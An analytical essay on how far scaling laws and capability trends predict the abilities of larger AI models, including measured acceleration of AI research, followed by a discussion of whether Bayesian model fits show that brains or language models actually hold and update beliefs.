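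Theories even disagree about what happens when only one resource grows. Hoffmann's formula adds a term for model size to a term for the amount of text. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) derives a version in which only the larger of the two terms counts. If engineers made the 70-billion-parameter model ten times larger without adding text, then with Muennighoff's constants, adding the terms predicts a drop in loss of about 0.04, while taking the larger one predicts almost no drop. Researchers could test which version predicts better on much smaller models.

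### What changes the curve

A shortage of text is the best-understood reason for a curve to flatten. If D can't grow, the loss can't fall below e + b/D^β, however large the model. *Will we run out of data?* (2022) applies the formula to a fixed stock of 300 trillion tokens. By enlarging the model, engineers could still gain as much as a hundredfold increase in compute would bring with unlimited text, but this would take 100 to 1,000 times more compute. After that, progress would almost stop.

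Engineers can also train on the same text again. In the version of the formula that Muennighoff and colleagues proposed, U tokens of text repeated R times after the first pass are worth

U + U × d × (1 − e^(−R/d))

tokens of new text, where d is a fitted constant and this e is the base of natural logarithms, not the floor. The first few repeats are worth nearly as much as new text if d is large, but even endless repetition is worth no more than 1 + d times the original. A law fitted only to models that saw each text once would miss this completely.

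New training methods can change the constants. Most language models learn to predict the next token, while diffusion language models learn to fill in missing tokens. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) finds similar exponents for the two methods, so model size and the amount of training text should still grow at similar rates as compute increases. But for the same compute, the optimal diffusion model needed 2.2 to 6.7 times more text than Hoffmann's rule gives and was correspondingly smaller.

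Ordinary improvements in training methods also add up. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimates that better methods halve the compute needed to reach a given loss about every 9 months, though the figure could be anywhere from 4 to 19 months. At the central estimate, three years of progress reduce the compute needed by a factor of about 17. Companies may need years to build the computers for a model far beyond the fitted range, and they will probably have better training methods by then. A law fitted to the old methods would then predict too high a loss, even if it described those methods perfectly.

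## Does predicted loss predict abilities?

Most claims about future AI concern what systems will be able to do, such as write software, pass a medical exam or help someone build a weapon. A scaling law predicts only loss, so using one to support such a claim also requires inferring performance on downstream tasks from loss.

Researchers usually take this second step by fitting another curve. They measure the loss and the test scores of some small models and look for a formula that connects the two. In the best case, a model's score y depends on its loss x as

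y = a × exp(c × x) + b,

where a, b and c are fitted constants. Plotting the score against the exponential then gives a straight line, which is easy to extend to larger models.

In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) checked how often loss predicts task scores, using results that Gadre and colleagues had published in 2024 for 46 well-known tasks. Scores improved smoothly and predictably on only 18 of the 46, or 39 per cent. On the other 28, scores got worse as loss improved, changed direction partway, scattered too widely to be useful, showed no trend, or barely moved and then rose sharply. The 39 per cent comes from one collection of models and tasks, so it is not a general success rate, but irregular scaling was common among these standard tasks.

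Models trained on different texts have to be compared by their loss on the same text, and the choice of that text also matters. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on C4, a large collection of web pages, with models trained on RedPajama, a more varied collection. They plotted the models' scores on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible ending to a description of an everyday scene, against their loss on C4 and against their loss on code in 100 programming languages. With loss measured on C4, both sets of models followed the same curve. With loss measured on code, the C4 models scored far higher than RedPajama models with the same loss. This is probably because C4 contains very little code, so models trained on it predict code badly, but HellaSwag doesn't require knowledge of code. On another test, which involves answering questions about a passage, changing the text used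 to measure loss reversed which training collection looked better.

Small differences in method can have similar effects. Gadre's team and a team led by Magnusson both tested models on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of common sense. In Gadre's results the scores changed direction as loss fell, while in Magnusson's they followed a clean curve. The two teams used different model designs and formatted the questions differently, and Gadre's team offered fewer answer choices. On a test of yes-or-no questions, Magnusson's results showed no trend because the models covered too narrow a range of losses. The trend was visible in Gadre's results, which covered a wider range. Lourie and colleagues think that better techniques may eventually make such laws reliable. Until then, they advise researchers to check for a law in their own setting before relying on it.

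### Equal loss on the same text

*LLMs on the Line*, by Mayilvahanan and colleagues, seems to point the other way. It used more than 6,000 checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different stages of training. Some of the models were Llamas, which have the usual design for language models, and others were Mambas, which work quite differently. A model's loss on test questions followed from its loss on general text by a power law:

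L_test = K × (L_text − E_text)^κ + E_test,

where the two E terms are floors and K and κ are fitted constants. Changing the size, the design or the training settings hardly moved this curve, but changing the training text moved it a long way.

For example, one Llama and one Mamba, each with about 420 million parameters, were trained on roughly 8 billion tokens of educational web pages. The Llama's average loss was 3.58 on general text and 4.04 on five tests, and the Mamba's was 3.63 and 3.88. A Mamba of the same size trained on C4 had a similar loss on general text (3.61), but its loss on the tests was 4.75.

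These findings are compatible with Lourie and colleagues' results, partly because the two teams measured different things. Mayilvahanan's test loss depends only on the probability a model assigns to the correct answer. A test score also depends on the probabilities of the wrong answers, because the model has to rank the correct one above them. Suppose a larger model raises the probability of the correct answer from 0.05 to 0.10, but also raises that of a wrong answer from 0.10 to 0.15. The loss on the correct answer falls from 3.0 to 2.3, but the model still gets the question wrong. Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that their law fitted equally well on a set of hard school science questions on which a Mamba model never did better than guessing.

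It is also easier to infer that two models with the same loss have similar abilities than to predict the abilities of a model with a lower loss. Two models with the same loss can get the same score even on a task where scores fall as loss improves, since both are at the same point on the curve. Lourie and colleagues accept that models with equal loss tend to perform alike. An engineer who switches to a new design but keeps the training text can therefore expect similar abilities at a similar loss. To predict the abilities of a much larger model, the engineer must also assume that the curve continues to losses no model has reached, and that the training text stays much the same. Companies often change their training text, and they also train models further after the models have learned to predict text, for instance by reinforcement learning. *LLMs on the Line* deliberately covers only conventional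 training.

Hu and colleagues isolated the error in the second step, predicting accuracy from loss, by giving the commonly used S-shaped curve the true loss at every later point in training. Its predictions of accuracy on 66 tasks were still off by an average of 3.56 percentage points. Its errors were about four times as large for models from other families as for new runs of the models it was fitted to.

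One problem is that two models with the same average loss can differ in what they do well. A model that gives every correct token in a text a probability of 0.37 has a loss of 1. So does a model that gives the correct tokens 0.9 in the first half and 0.15 in the second, but this model is far more dependable on whatever the first half is about. Hu's neural network uses the separate probabilities, and its average error was 1.99 points even without the later losses as input. It does need the model's test scores from the first fifth of the training run, so it can help an engineer decide whether to finish a run but can't predict the abilities of a model that nobody has started to train.

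### Smooth gains that look sudden

In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues described abilities as emergent when models below a certain size did little better than chance on a task and larger ones did well. The finding worried people because it suggested that a dangerous ability could appear without warning. In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued that some of these jumps in performance came from the way researchers had scored the tasks.

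Suppose a task requires ten correct steps in a row, and a model gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others. It completes the task with probability p¹⁰.

| Chance of getting one step right | Chance of getting all ten right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 60% | 0.6% |
| 70% | 2.8% |
| 80% | 10.7% |
| 90% | 34.9% |
| 99% | 90.4% |

If testers give each model 20 attempts and count only completed tasks, the most likely number of successes is zero for models that get 50, 60 or 70 per cent of steps right, and seven for a model that gets 90 per cent right. The ability seems to appear suddenly, although testers who score every step see steady gains of ten points.

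This explanation is correct for many tasks, and few people now argue about it in general terms. But better scoring doesn't remove every jump. Lourie and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Zhao and colleagues in which some abilities stayed "stubbornly emergent". The arithmetic also can't explain scores that fall as models improve, because p¹⁰ rises whenever p does.

Even where the arithmetic applies, forecasting is difficult, because a small error in predicting accuracy on each step can produce a large error in predicting success on the whole task. On a task with 100 steps, a model that gets 98 per cent of steps right succeeds 13 per cent of the time, and one that gets 99 per cent right succeeds 37 per cent of the time.

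### Trends fitted to dates

Forecasters can also ignore loss and extend the trend in abilities over time. The research group Epoch AI combines results from many standard tests into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It fitted a straight line to the scores of models that set a record when released. Since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, the record has risen by about 14 points a year. For earlier models and others without reasoning, the rise was 6 points a year.

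Epoch fitted the line to data from 1 September 2026. Extended to 12 November, it gives a score of 168.0, with a 90 per cent chance that the next record model falls between 164.5 and 174.1. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, and Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that it scored 174. The line wouldn't have reached that score for another five months. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra soon joined it at the top of the index, according to Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

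A score at the edge of the interval isn't enough to reject the line, and Bogaart and colleagues call Fable's result "just one data point". Epoch had also just changed how it calculates scores, which moved them by about a point on average. The older line, for models without reasoning, was much more clearly wrong. Extended to November 2026, it gives about 146, which is 28 points too low.

Models improve over time because companies buy more computing power, collect more data and invent new methods, so the bridging premise for a trend over time is that these continue at a similar pace. A new method can raise abilities above the trend line, as reasoning did. Bogaart and colleagues report that the computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, after growing about six times in 2023. If that growth slowed sharply, abilities could fall below the line even if every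 scaling law remained accurate.

The line itself depends on how the data are analysed. In an earlier version of its analysis, Epoch AI put the change of pace in April 2024 and estimated growth of 8 points a year before it and 15 after. In a report on four measures of progress, it found strong evidence of acceleration in three. Two straight lines fitted best, but for any one measure several upward-bending curves also fitted well, so Epoch could not give a precise growth rate. Curves that fit past data similarly well can give very different forecasts for five years ahead, as can scaling laws with different floors.

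### Measuring whether AI speeds up its own development

AI that improves AI, which Yudkowsky argued about in 2008, would make progress depart from any straight-line trend. In November 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published the most direct measurement so far of this effect. Its staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that they concluded Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. They were confident that faster growth in computing power didn't explain this, and tentatively guessed that help from AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration.

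Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the central estimate as 1.9 times the rate from March 2024 to October 2025, on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models gave 1.4. Outsiders can't check much of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

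The acceleration in late 2025 may have happened without help from AI. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, that OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company started training them to reason. Anthropic's models didn't show a similar change until late 2025. On this account, each company sped up once, for the same reason. METR itself thinks that factors other than AI probably contributed to the acceleration.

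Fable 5.2's high score is consistent with both explanations. Anthropic was improving slightly faster than OpenAI even before either company sped up, so nostalgebraist would also expect the score to be above a line set mostly by OpenAI's models. If Anthropic has simply caught up on reasoning, its progress should now follow a new straight line, but if AI is doing more and more of the research, the line should keep getting steeper. Someone who writes down both predictions now could test them within a year or so.

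Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 no significant speed-up in its own progress, although AI was writing most of its production code. Writing code is only part of research, so a company can automate most of its coding and still wait just as long for experiments to finish. The lab's Gemini 4 Argon model scored 166 on Epoch's index (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*), close to the record the line predicts for that month. By the end of November, however, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in the lab's recent gains.

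The boldest forecast assumes that the acceleration compounds. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) writes that if it does, a "naive extrapolation" implies superintelligence within a year. In a simplified version, suppose AI doubles the speed of research each time the index gains 14 points, and the first gain takes 12 months. The next gain then takes six months, the one after that three, and so on. Since 12 + 6 + 3 + … never exceeds 24, the index passes every level within two years.

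The sum is correct, but it assumes that every doubling takes the same 14 points, and METR has measured only about one doubling. According to Lorica, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. That is a good reason to take the possibility seriously and keep measuring, but it is much weaker evidence for a fifth or sixth doubling, which would depend on methods, chips and experiments that nobody has seen.

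### What the evidence supports about much larger models

Predictions of loss have the best support, as long as engineers keep the training methods and text much the same. Predictions of average ability have been fairly accurate over a few months, with errors of several points on Epoch's index. But an average can hide large differences between abilities. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra scored 166 overall at release, with 170 in mathematics and 164 in software engineering. Claude Fable 5.1 scored lower overall, at 164, but higher in software engineering, at 167.

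A single ability can also change much faster than the average. Mantell and Stewart report that within six months the best models went from struggling to beat the strategy game *Slay the Spire* to winning over 90 per cent of their games at the basic difficulty. Epoch's line rises by only about seven points in that time. Other abilities lag behind. Hong gave six models real tasks from Epoch's work, and none of them, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard Epoch sets for its employees.

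Loss is an even poorer guide to rare abilities. Suppose a dangerous piece of knowledge affects one token in a million, and a larger model raises the probability of the correct token there from 1 to 99 per cent. The loss on that token falls by 4.6, but the average loss falls by only 0.0000046. The Marin project's forecast for its 25-billion-parameter model was accurate to within 0.2 per cent, or about 0.004 on a loss of 2. That margin is nearly 900 times the change in average loss, so a forecast as accurate as Marin's could easily fail to show that the model had gained the knowledge.

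People therefore have to test for dangerous abilities directly. Bogaart and colleagues describe an experiment in which Epoch gave GLM 5.3, a model anyone can download, the published security fixes for the Firefox browser. The model worked out the flaws behind them and built working attacks on six recent versions that didn't yet have the fixes, for about $1,000 each. It failed to do this with Chrome, though Epoch thinks better instructions or a stronger model might succeed. No one could have predicted from the model's loss or its place on the index that it would succeed with Firefox and fail with Chrome.

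Dispositions, meaning what a system tends to do with its abilities, are even further from what a scaling law measures. A company could train one copy of a model to refuse requests for such attacks and another copy to carry them out, and their losses on ordinary text might hardly differ. None of the studies that link loss to test scores measured dispositions, so they can't support a forecast that much larger models will be obedient, or that they will be treacherous.

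Even people with direct access to a finished model may not be able to tell what it can do. Anthropic sets a threshold meant to give early warning of AI taking over research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that its models of July 2026 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed that threshold.

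## What does a good fit to a Bayesian model show about an agent?

A scaling law describes how well a system performs but not how it works. A Bayesian model of an agent goes further by describing the agent as holding beliefs of various strengths and revising them by Bayes' theorem. Such models fit a good deal of human behaviour, and researchers have recently tried them on language models. A good fit may not be enough to show that the agent really holds and revises beliefs in this way.

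People who draw this conclusion often run together three claims:

1. A rational agent should revise its beliefs by Bayes' theorem.
2. A particular agent's behaviour matches what Bayes' theorem prescribes.
3. The agent works by representing probabilities and updating them.

Suppose an actuary uses Bayes' theorem to fill in a table of insurance premiums. A clerk who reads premiums from the table then charges each customer exactly what the Bayesian calculation gives. But the clerk isn't updating any probabilities, and may never have heard of doing so.

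### Bets that lose either way

The best-known argument that beliefs should obey the laws of probability comes from Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti. Suppose someone is 51 per cent confident that it will rain tomorrow and 51 per cent confident that it won't. If her confidence sets the price she considers fair, she will pay 51 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it rains and 51 cents for one worth $1 if it doesn't. She will then have spent $1.02 on tickets that together pay exactly $1. A set of bets that guarantees a loss is called a Dutch book. Beliefs are coherent in this sense if nobody can make a Dutch book against them.

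This argument covers beliefs held at one time. David Lewis and Paul Teller extended it to changes of belief, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* works through an example whose numbers also fit a day at the races. A gambler thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the track will be wet, and a 50 per cent chance that a certain horse will win if it is. By Bayes' theorem, she should be 50 per cent confident in the horse once she learns that the track is wet. She plans to be 60 per cent confident instead. A bookmaker who knows this offers her three bets:

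1. Today she pays $2 for a ticket worth $10 if the track is wet.
2. Today she sells the bookmaker, for $50, a ticket worth $100 if the horse wins. If the track is dry, they cancel the sale.
3. If the track turns out to be wet, she pays $60 for a ticket worth $100 if the horse wins.

If the track is dry, she loses the $2 she paid for the first ticket. If it is wet, she gains $8 on that ticket but loses $10 by selling a ticket on the horse for $50 and buying an identical one for $60, so she is again down $2 whether or not the horse wins. Each bet looked fair to her when she made it. Her certain loss equals the chance of a wet track times the $10 gap between the two prices.

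The arithmetic is beyond dispute, but the conclusion about rationality also depends on a link between beliefs and bets. The main entry on the subject in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several weaknesses in that link. The gambler can refuse to bet. A careless bookmaker could take the other side of every bet and guarantee her a gain. A person can also have good reasons for a belief that exposes her to a loss. For example, someone who has no idea whether a particular hundred-digit number is prime might sensibly be 50 per cent confident that it is, but the answer is a matter of logic, so anyone who knew it could bet against her and be sure of winning.

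Gallow points out in *Diachronic Dutch Books & Evidential Import* that the theorem behind the argument about changes of belief also assumes that the things a person might learn exclude one another, as "wet" and "dry" do. Without that assumption, people can avoid a sure loss without following Bayes' theorem. *Diachronic Dutch book arguments* notes that similar bets also support the Reflection Principle, which requires people to believe now what they expect to believe later. That principle has convincing counterexamples. For instance, someone who expects to be drunk by midnight and certain that she can drive home safely shouldn't be certain of it now.

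Philosophers have other arguments for updating by Bayes' theorem, and *What is conditionalization and why should we do it?* (2019) discusses four in all. Even a sound argument about how agents should reason wouldn't show how any agent actually reasons, so evidence for that has to come from experiments.

### Sight and touch

Some of the most persuasive evidence comes from a 2002 experiment by Marc Ernst and Martin Banks on how people combine sight and touch. People judged which of two ridges was taller, sometimes by touch alone, sometimes by sight alone, and sometimes with both. Ernst and Banks added four amounts of visual noise to make sight more or less reliable. *Bayes in the Brain*, by Colombo and Seriès, explains the method in detail.

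Let V be the height that sight suggests and T the height that touch suggests, with variances σ_V² and σ_T². If the errors are independent and follow bell curves, and every height is equally likely beforehand, Bayes' theorem gives the best estimate as

w_V × V + w_T × T, where w_V = (1/σ_V²) / (1/σ_V² + 1/σ_T²) and w_T = 1 − w_V.

Each sense therefore counts in proportion to its reliability. Suppose sight is typically off by 1 mm and touch by 2 mm. The variances are 1 and 4, so sight gets a weight of 0.8 and touch 0.2. If a ridge looks 55 mm high and feels 50 mm high, the best estimate is 54 mm. If noise raises sight's typical error to 4 mm, the weights swap and the best estimate drops to 51 mm.

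The formula also predicts how accurate people should be with both senses together. The variance of the combined estimate is

σ_V²σ_T² / (σ_V² + σ_T²),

which is always smaller than either variance alone. In the example with clear sight, it is 0.8, so the typical error falls to about 0.9 mm. Ernst and Banks measured the variances for sight and touch separately, calculated the variance for both together, and found that people's real performance was very close to it. They had nothing left to adjust by that stage, so this was a demanding test, and people passed it.

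Some neuroscientists drew a much larger conclusion. Colombo and Seriès quote Wei Ji Ma and colleagues, who wrote in 2006 that such findings imply that neural circuits "must represent probability distributions". Defenders of this view can argue that it would be a miracle for Bayesian models to keep predicting what people do if the brain didn't work this way.

A good fit may not show that an agent performs Bayesian calculations, because other mechanisms can produce the same behaviour. Laurence Maloney and Pascal Mamassian showed in 2009 that an observer who uses a look-up table can combine cues almost perfectly. The observer learns by trial and error how much to trust sight at each level of visual noise, then applies the rule that has worked. It never calculates a variance or represents a probability. For the four levels of visual noise in Ernst and Banks's experiment, the table would need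 only four entries.

Colombo and Seriès therefore recommend treating these models as instruments for predicting behaviour, at least for now. Philosophers call this instrumentalism and contrast it with realism, the view that a good model identifies the real parts and activities of the system. Colombo and Seriès also note that modellers usually choose their assumptions for mathematical convenience. For instance, Ernst and Banks assumed that all heights were equally likely beforehand, though people's senses have adapted to a world where some sizes are much more common than others.

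Realists also can't easily defend their view by appealing to the general virtues of the Bayesian approach. Colombo, Elkin and Hartmann (2018), in *Being Realist about Bayes, and the Predictive Processing Theory of Mind*, argue that the approach isn't simpler, more unifying or more rational than other ways of explaining how minds handle uncertainty. Ernst and Banks tested a "black-box" model. Williams and Drayson, in *Realism and instrumentalism in Bayesian cognitive science*, distinguish such models, which relate a system's inputs to its outputs, from models that make claims about the neural mechanisms in between.

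Maloney and Mamassian proposed a test that could separate the two kinds of observer. People would first learn a task in which tall ridges are common and overestimates and underestimates are penalized equally. They would then learn a second task in which short ridges are common and overestimates are penalized more heavily. In the final task, tall ridges would be common and overestimates would again be penalized more heavily. People who store the ridge frequencies separately from the penalties can recombine the two and do well almost at once. People who store a look-up table for each task have no table for the new combination, so they need practice. Colombo and Seriès report that few researchers had used Bayesian models in this way.

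Evidence from inside the brain would help too. Das, Ray and Bhattacharya (2026), in *Recursive Gaussian Processes and the Bayesian Brain*, accept that behaviour alone can't justify realism, but think that research on the brain's circuits can. On the theory they favour, cells deep in the cortex send predictions down to earlier stages of processing, and cells nearer the surface send back the errors. They cite the brain's weaker response to a repeated sound, though tired neurons could also explain that. They also cite its response when an expected sound fails to come, which tiredness can't explain. This second response is good evidence that the brain predicts its input. But a brain could expect a sound without attaching a probability to it, so the response doesn't establish that the brain does Bayesian updating.

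### Priors that can fit anything

In 2012 the psychologists Jeffrey Bowers and Colin Davis argued that Bayesian modellers can adjust the prior (the probabilities an agent starts with) until the model fits whatever people do.

Suppose a ridge looks 55 mm high and someone says it is 52 mm. A modeller can explain her answer by assuming that she expected a height of about 49 mm and gave equal weight to that expectation and to what she saw. If she had said 58 mm, the modeller could have assumed that she expected 61 mm. Because the modeller can choose the expectation to match either answer, the fit is no evidence that she uses Bayes' theorem. Similarly, an observer who explains every refusal of money by saying that the person also values honour has no evidence that the person maximises expected utility.

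Thomas Griffiths and colleagues replied that Bowers and Davis had not compared the Bayesian approach with specific alternatives, which may be just as flexible. The charge is also unconvincing once the modeller has to keep the same prior. If the person in the example expects 49 mm and gives her eyes half the weight, the model predicts that she will say 55 mm when a ridge looks 61 mm high, so an answer of 60 mm would count against it.

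Some researchers have begun to measure these assumptions instead of choosing them. Konrad Körding and Daniel Wolpert, for example, used people's choices in a movement task to estimate their loss function, or how much they minded errors of different sizes. The loss rose roughly with the square of the error when errors were small, but much more slowly when they were large. Colombo and Seriès warn that priors and loss functions measured in one task may not carry over to another. If they don't, the modeller has to measure them again for each task, and the model predicts little outside the task where they were measured.

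### The free energy principle

The neuroscientist Karl Friston has applied Bayesian ideas much more widely. His free energy principle starts from a quantity that statisticians use to approximate Bayes' theorem when exact calculation is too hard. Let o be what an agent observes, s a possible hidden cause, p(s, o) the probability of the two together in the agent's model, and q(s) the agent's current belief in each cause. The variational free energy is

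F = Σ q(s) ln(q(s) / p(s, o)).

It reaches its lowest possible value, −ln p(o), exactly when q matches the answer that Bayes' theorem gives.

Suppose a walker hears a rustle, which could be a fox or the wind. Before the rustle, she gives the fox a probability of 0.1 and the wind 0.9. A fox would make that noise with probability 0.9 and the wind with probability 0.1, so each cause has a joint probability of 0.09 with the rustle. If she keeps her old beliefs, F is 2.08. If she changes them to 0.5 for each cause, F falls to its minimum, 1.71. A system that keeps adjusting its beliefs to lower F will therefore reach the beliefs that Bayes' theorem gives.

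According to Friston's principle, any system that organizes itself and stays intact over time must minimize its free energy. To apply this to a living thing, the principle's supporters need a boundary between inside and outside, and they use a statistical idea called a Markov blanket. This is a set of variables that separates two other sets, so that once you know the blanket, learning about one side tells you nothing more about the other. Gottwald and Braun (2020), in *The Two Kinds of Free Energy and the Bayesian Revolution*, describe a farm on which fertilizer affects the next harvest only through soil quality. Soil quality is the blanket here, so if you already know it, learning how much fertilizer the farmer used won't improve your forecast of the harvest.

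Jelle Bruineberg and colleagues object that supporters of the principle have changed what the blanket means. In the farm example, it is a feature of the scientist's model, but in the literature on free energy, researchers often treat it as a real boundary, such as the edge of an organism, across which the organism makes inferences about the world. They call the original idea a "Pearl blanket", after the computer scientist Judea Pearl, and the newer one a "Friston blanket". Bruineberg and colleagues argue that the success of the statistical tool doesn't show that organisms have such boundaries or make such inferences.

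Ramstead (2021), in *The empire strikes back*, answers that both are the same mathematical object in different settings. The number 1, for example, is the same number among the whole numbers, where nothing lies between it and 2, as among the real numbers, where infinitely many numbers do. He also sees the free energy principle as a branch of physics, not a claim about the ultimate nature of things. He takes an instrumentalist view of it, on which all scientific models are literally false but useful. Scientists model an organism *as if* it were inferring the causes of what it senses.

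I think this answer protects the principle by giving up the conclusion that made it exciting. Bruineberg and colleagues can accept that the mathematics is the same, since they dispute what it describes. And if the principle is an as-if model, its success doesn't show that organisms hold beliefs. Its generality is a further problem, because if every system that stays intact fits the description, learning that a particular system fits it tells us almost nothing about how that system differs from the rest. Supporters can still use the principle to build specific models of a brain or a cell, but each model needs its own tests before we have reason to believe it.

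### Beliefs that shouldn't drift

Researchers can run such tests on language models, whose inputs they control completely. A model can pick up a pattern from examples in its prompt without any change to its weights. This is called in-context learning, and several teams had suggested that it is a form of Bayesian updating. In *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) tested for a condition that any Bayesian must satisfy when the order of the examples carries no information.

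They used the martingale condition, under which the belief an agent expects to have later must equal the belief it has now. Suppose an agent starts with no idea how biased a coin is and sees seven heads in ten tosses. By Bayes' theorem, the probability of heads on the next toss is 8/12, or 2/3. If that toss is heads, the probability will rise to 9/13, and if it is tails, it will fall to 8/13. The average of the two, weighted by their chances, is

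2/3 × 9/13 + 1/3 × 8/13 = 2/3.

The agent knows its belief will move, but not in which direction. If it invents the next toss and treats the result as data, its belief still shouldn't move on average, because it has learned nothing about the coin.

Falck and colleagues gave models such as Llama 2, Mistral 7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 lists of coin tosses, numbers drawn from a bell curve, or patients with and without a symptom and a disease. They had the models continue the lists and checked whether the averages drifted further than a Bayesian's would. After 50 coin tosses, most models stayed within the expected range for another 25, though GPT-4 mostly didn't. Departures were more frequent when the models continued for another 100. With the bell-curve numbers, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly drifted too far in the main experiment, and both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 drifted too far with the patients.

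Falck and colleagues concluded that in-context learning is not Bayesian. The result is strongest for short continuations, because small errors add up over long ones. All the models tested are also now several generations old.

Passing the test would have shown less than failing it, because something with no beliefs can match a Bayesian's predictions. Suppose an urn starts with one red and one black ball, and each ball drawn at random is returned with another of the same colour. If seven of the first ten draws are red, the urn holds eight red balls out of twelve, so the chance of red on the next draw is 2/3. The urn's chances match the Bayesian's predictions about the coin exactly after any sequence of draws. De Finetti proved more generally that, under mild conditions, any process whose probabilities don't depend on the order of the data gives the same predictions as a Bayesian with some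 prior.

The urn also matters for a more encouraging result in *From Drift to Coherence* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026). The researchers thought that lists of random numbers were too unlike the way people use language models, so they asked Llama 3.1 8B to answer the same multiple-choice question repeatedly in one long sequence and recorded the probability it gave each option. The averages drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. Putting five answers from separate runs into the prompt removed most of the drift. Further training that penalized drift also removed most of it, without making the model less accurate.

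Kim and colleagues suggest that the model's earlier answers summarize its uncertainty. But if a model merely copied the mix of answers already on the page, its average would also stabilize, as the urn's does. They acknowledge that a stable average is necessary but not sufficient for the martingale condition.

### Coins, novelists and a rule with a short memory

Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, separated a model's starting beliefs from the way it revises them. They asked small open models to complete sentences such as "I flipped a coin and it landed on", in 50 different wordings. Every model favoured heads. When told that the coin was biased, models without instruction training still gave heads a probability of about 60 to 80 per cent, whatever bias the prompt stated. Showing the models the results of tosses reduced the error much more.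 Three tosses helped noticeably, though even 100 didn't remove the error completely.

The researchers then showed each model 50 tosses of a coin that landed heads 75 per cent of the time, followed by 50 of one that landed heads 25 per cent of the time. Ordinary Bayesian updating for a single coin described the models' answers poorly. A version that gives older tosses less weight fitted much better. It keeps one score for heads, α, and another for tails, β. After each toss, it multiplies both scores by a number γ between 0 and 1, then adds 1 to the score for the side that came up. The predicted chance of heads is α/(α + β).

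When γ is 1, the rule gives every past toss full weight. The best-fitting γ was 0.88 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.33 for OLMoE, a model from the Allen Institute for AI. Since the scores add up to about 1/(1 − γ) in the long run, Llama behaved as if it were using the equivalent of about eight tosses, and OLMoE about one and a half.

Forgetting is sensible when a coin may have changed. But after many tosses, this rule is just an average that gives recent results more weight. A good fit therefore can't distinguish a model that updates beliefs about a coin from one that mostly repeats recent results. Letting γ differ from model to model is also open to Bowers and Davis's complaint. Gupta and colleagues write that they don't claim the models themselves are explicitly Bayesian.

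Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, tested updates about more ordinary subjects. In one example, a speaker is about to name a favourite novelist, and the model assigns probabilities to Shakespeare and Jane Austen. The speaker then mentions a preference for "social observers", and the researchers measure the change in the log odds between the two writers. They compare this with the change that Bayes' theorem requires, calculated from the probabilities the model assigns to that remark if the speaker's favourite is Shakespeare and if it is Austen. The Bayesian Coherence Coefficient is the correlation between the two changes across 6,460 such comparisons.

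The coefficient ranged from 0.48 for the smallest GPT-2 to 0.74 for a Qwen 2.5 model with nearly 15 billion parameters, and its correlation with the logarithm of model size was 0.91. This is good evidence that larger models' updates follow Bayes' theorem more closely, at least among models of up to 15 billion parameters trained only to predict text.

However, a high correlation doesn't mean the updates are the right size, because a model that always moved exactly half as far as it should would still have a coefficient of 1. Every model moved too little on average, and even that Qwen model moved only 48 per cent as far as Bayes' theorem required. An update of that size would only about double the odds when the evidence should have multiplied them by four.

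### Dutch books against language models

Researchers can also test an agent's probabilities by constructing bets against them. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, showed 15 models the recent returns of a stock and asked for the probability that the next day's return would fall in various ranges. They asked each question in a separate conversation. A computer then found the set of bets that would guarantee the largest profit against the answers.

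In one case, a model gave a probability of 0.4000 to a small fall, 0.3833 to a small rise, and 0.8167 to either one. The first two add up to only 0.7833. A bookmaker could buy the two separate bets from the model and sell it the combined one, for a guaranteed profit of about 1.1 cents per dollar staked.

Average profits ranged from 0.2 cents per dollar against OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B to 20 cents against Mistral Small 3.2. Claude Fable 5 and three versions of GPT-5.6 fell in between. The more coherent models also tended to be more accurate, but a forecaster can be perfectly coherent and still inaccurate, for example by being certain that every stock will rise by 150 per cent tomorrow.

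Andrews and Sarkar studied GPT-OSS-120B more closely. It gave the same answer in all five repeats 95 per cent of the time, so its inconsistency wasn't mainly random. Adding a note such as "I'm feeling really optimistic about this" made it much easier to exploit. But when they asked about all 14 ranges in one message, the guaranteed profit almost disappeared.

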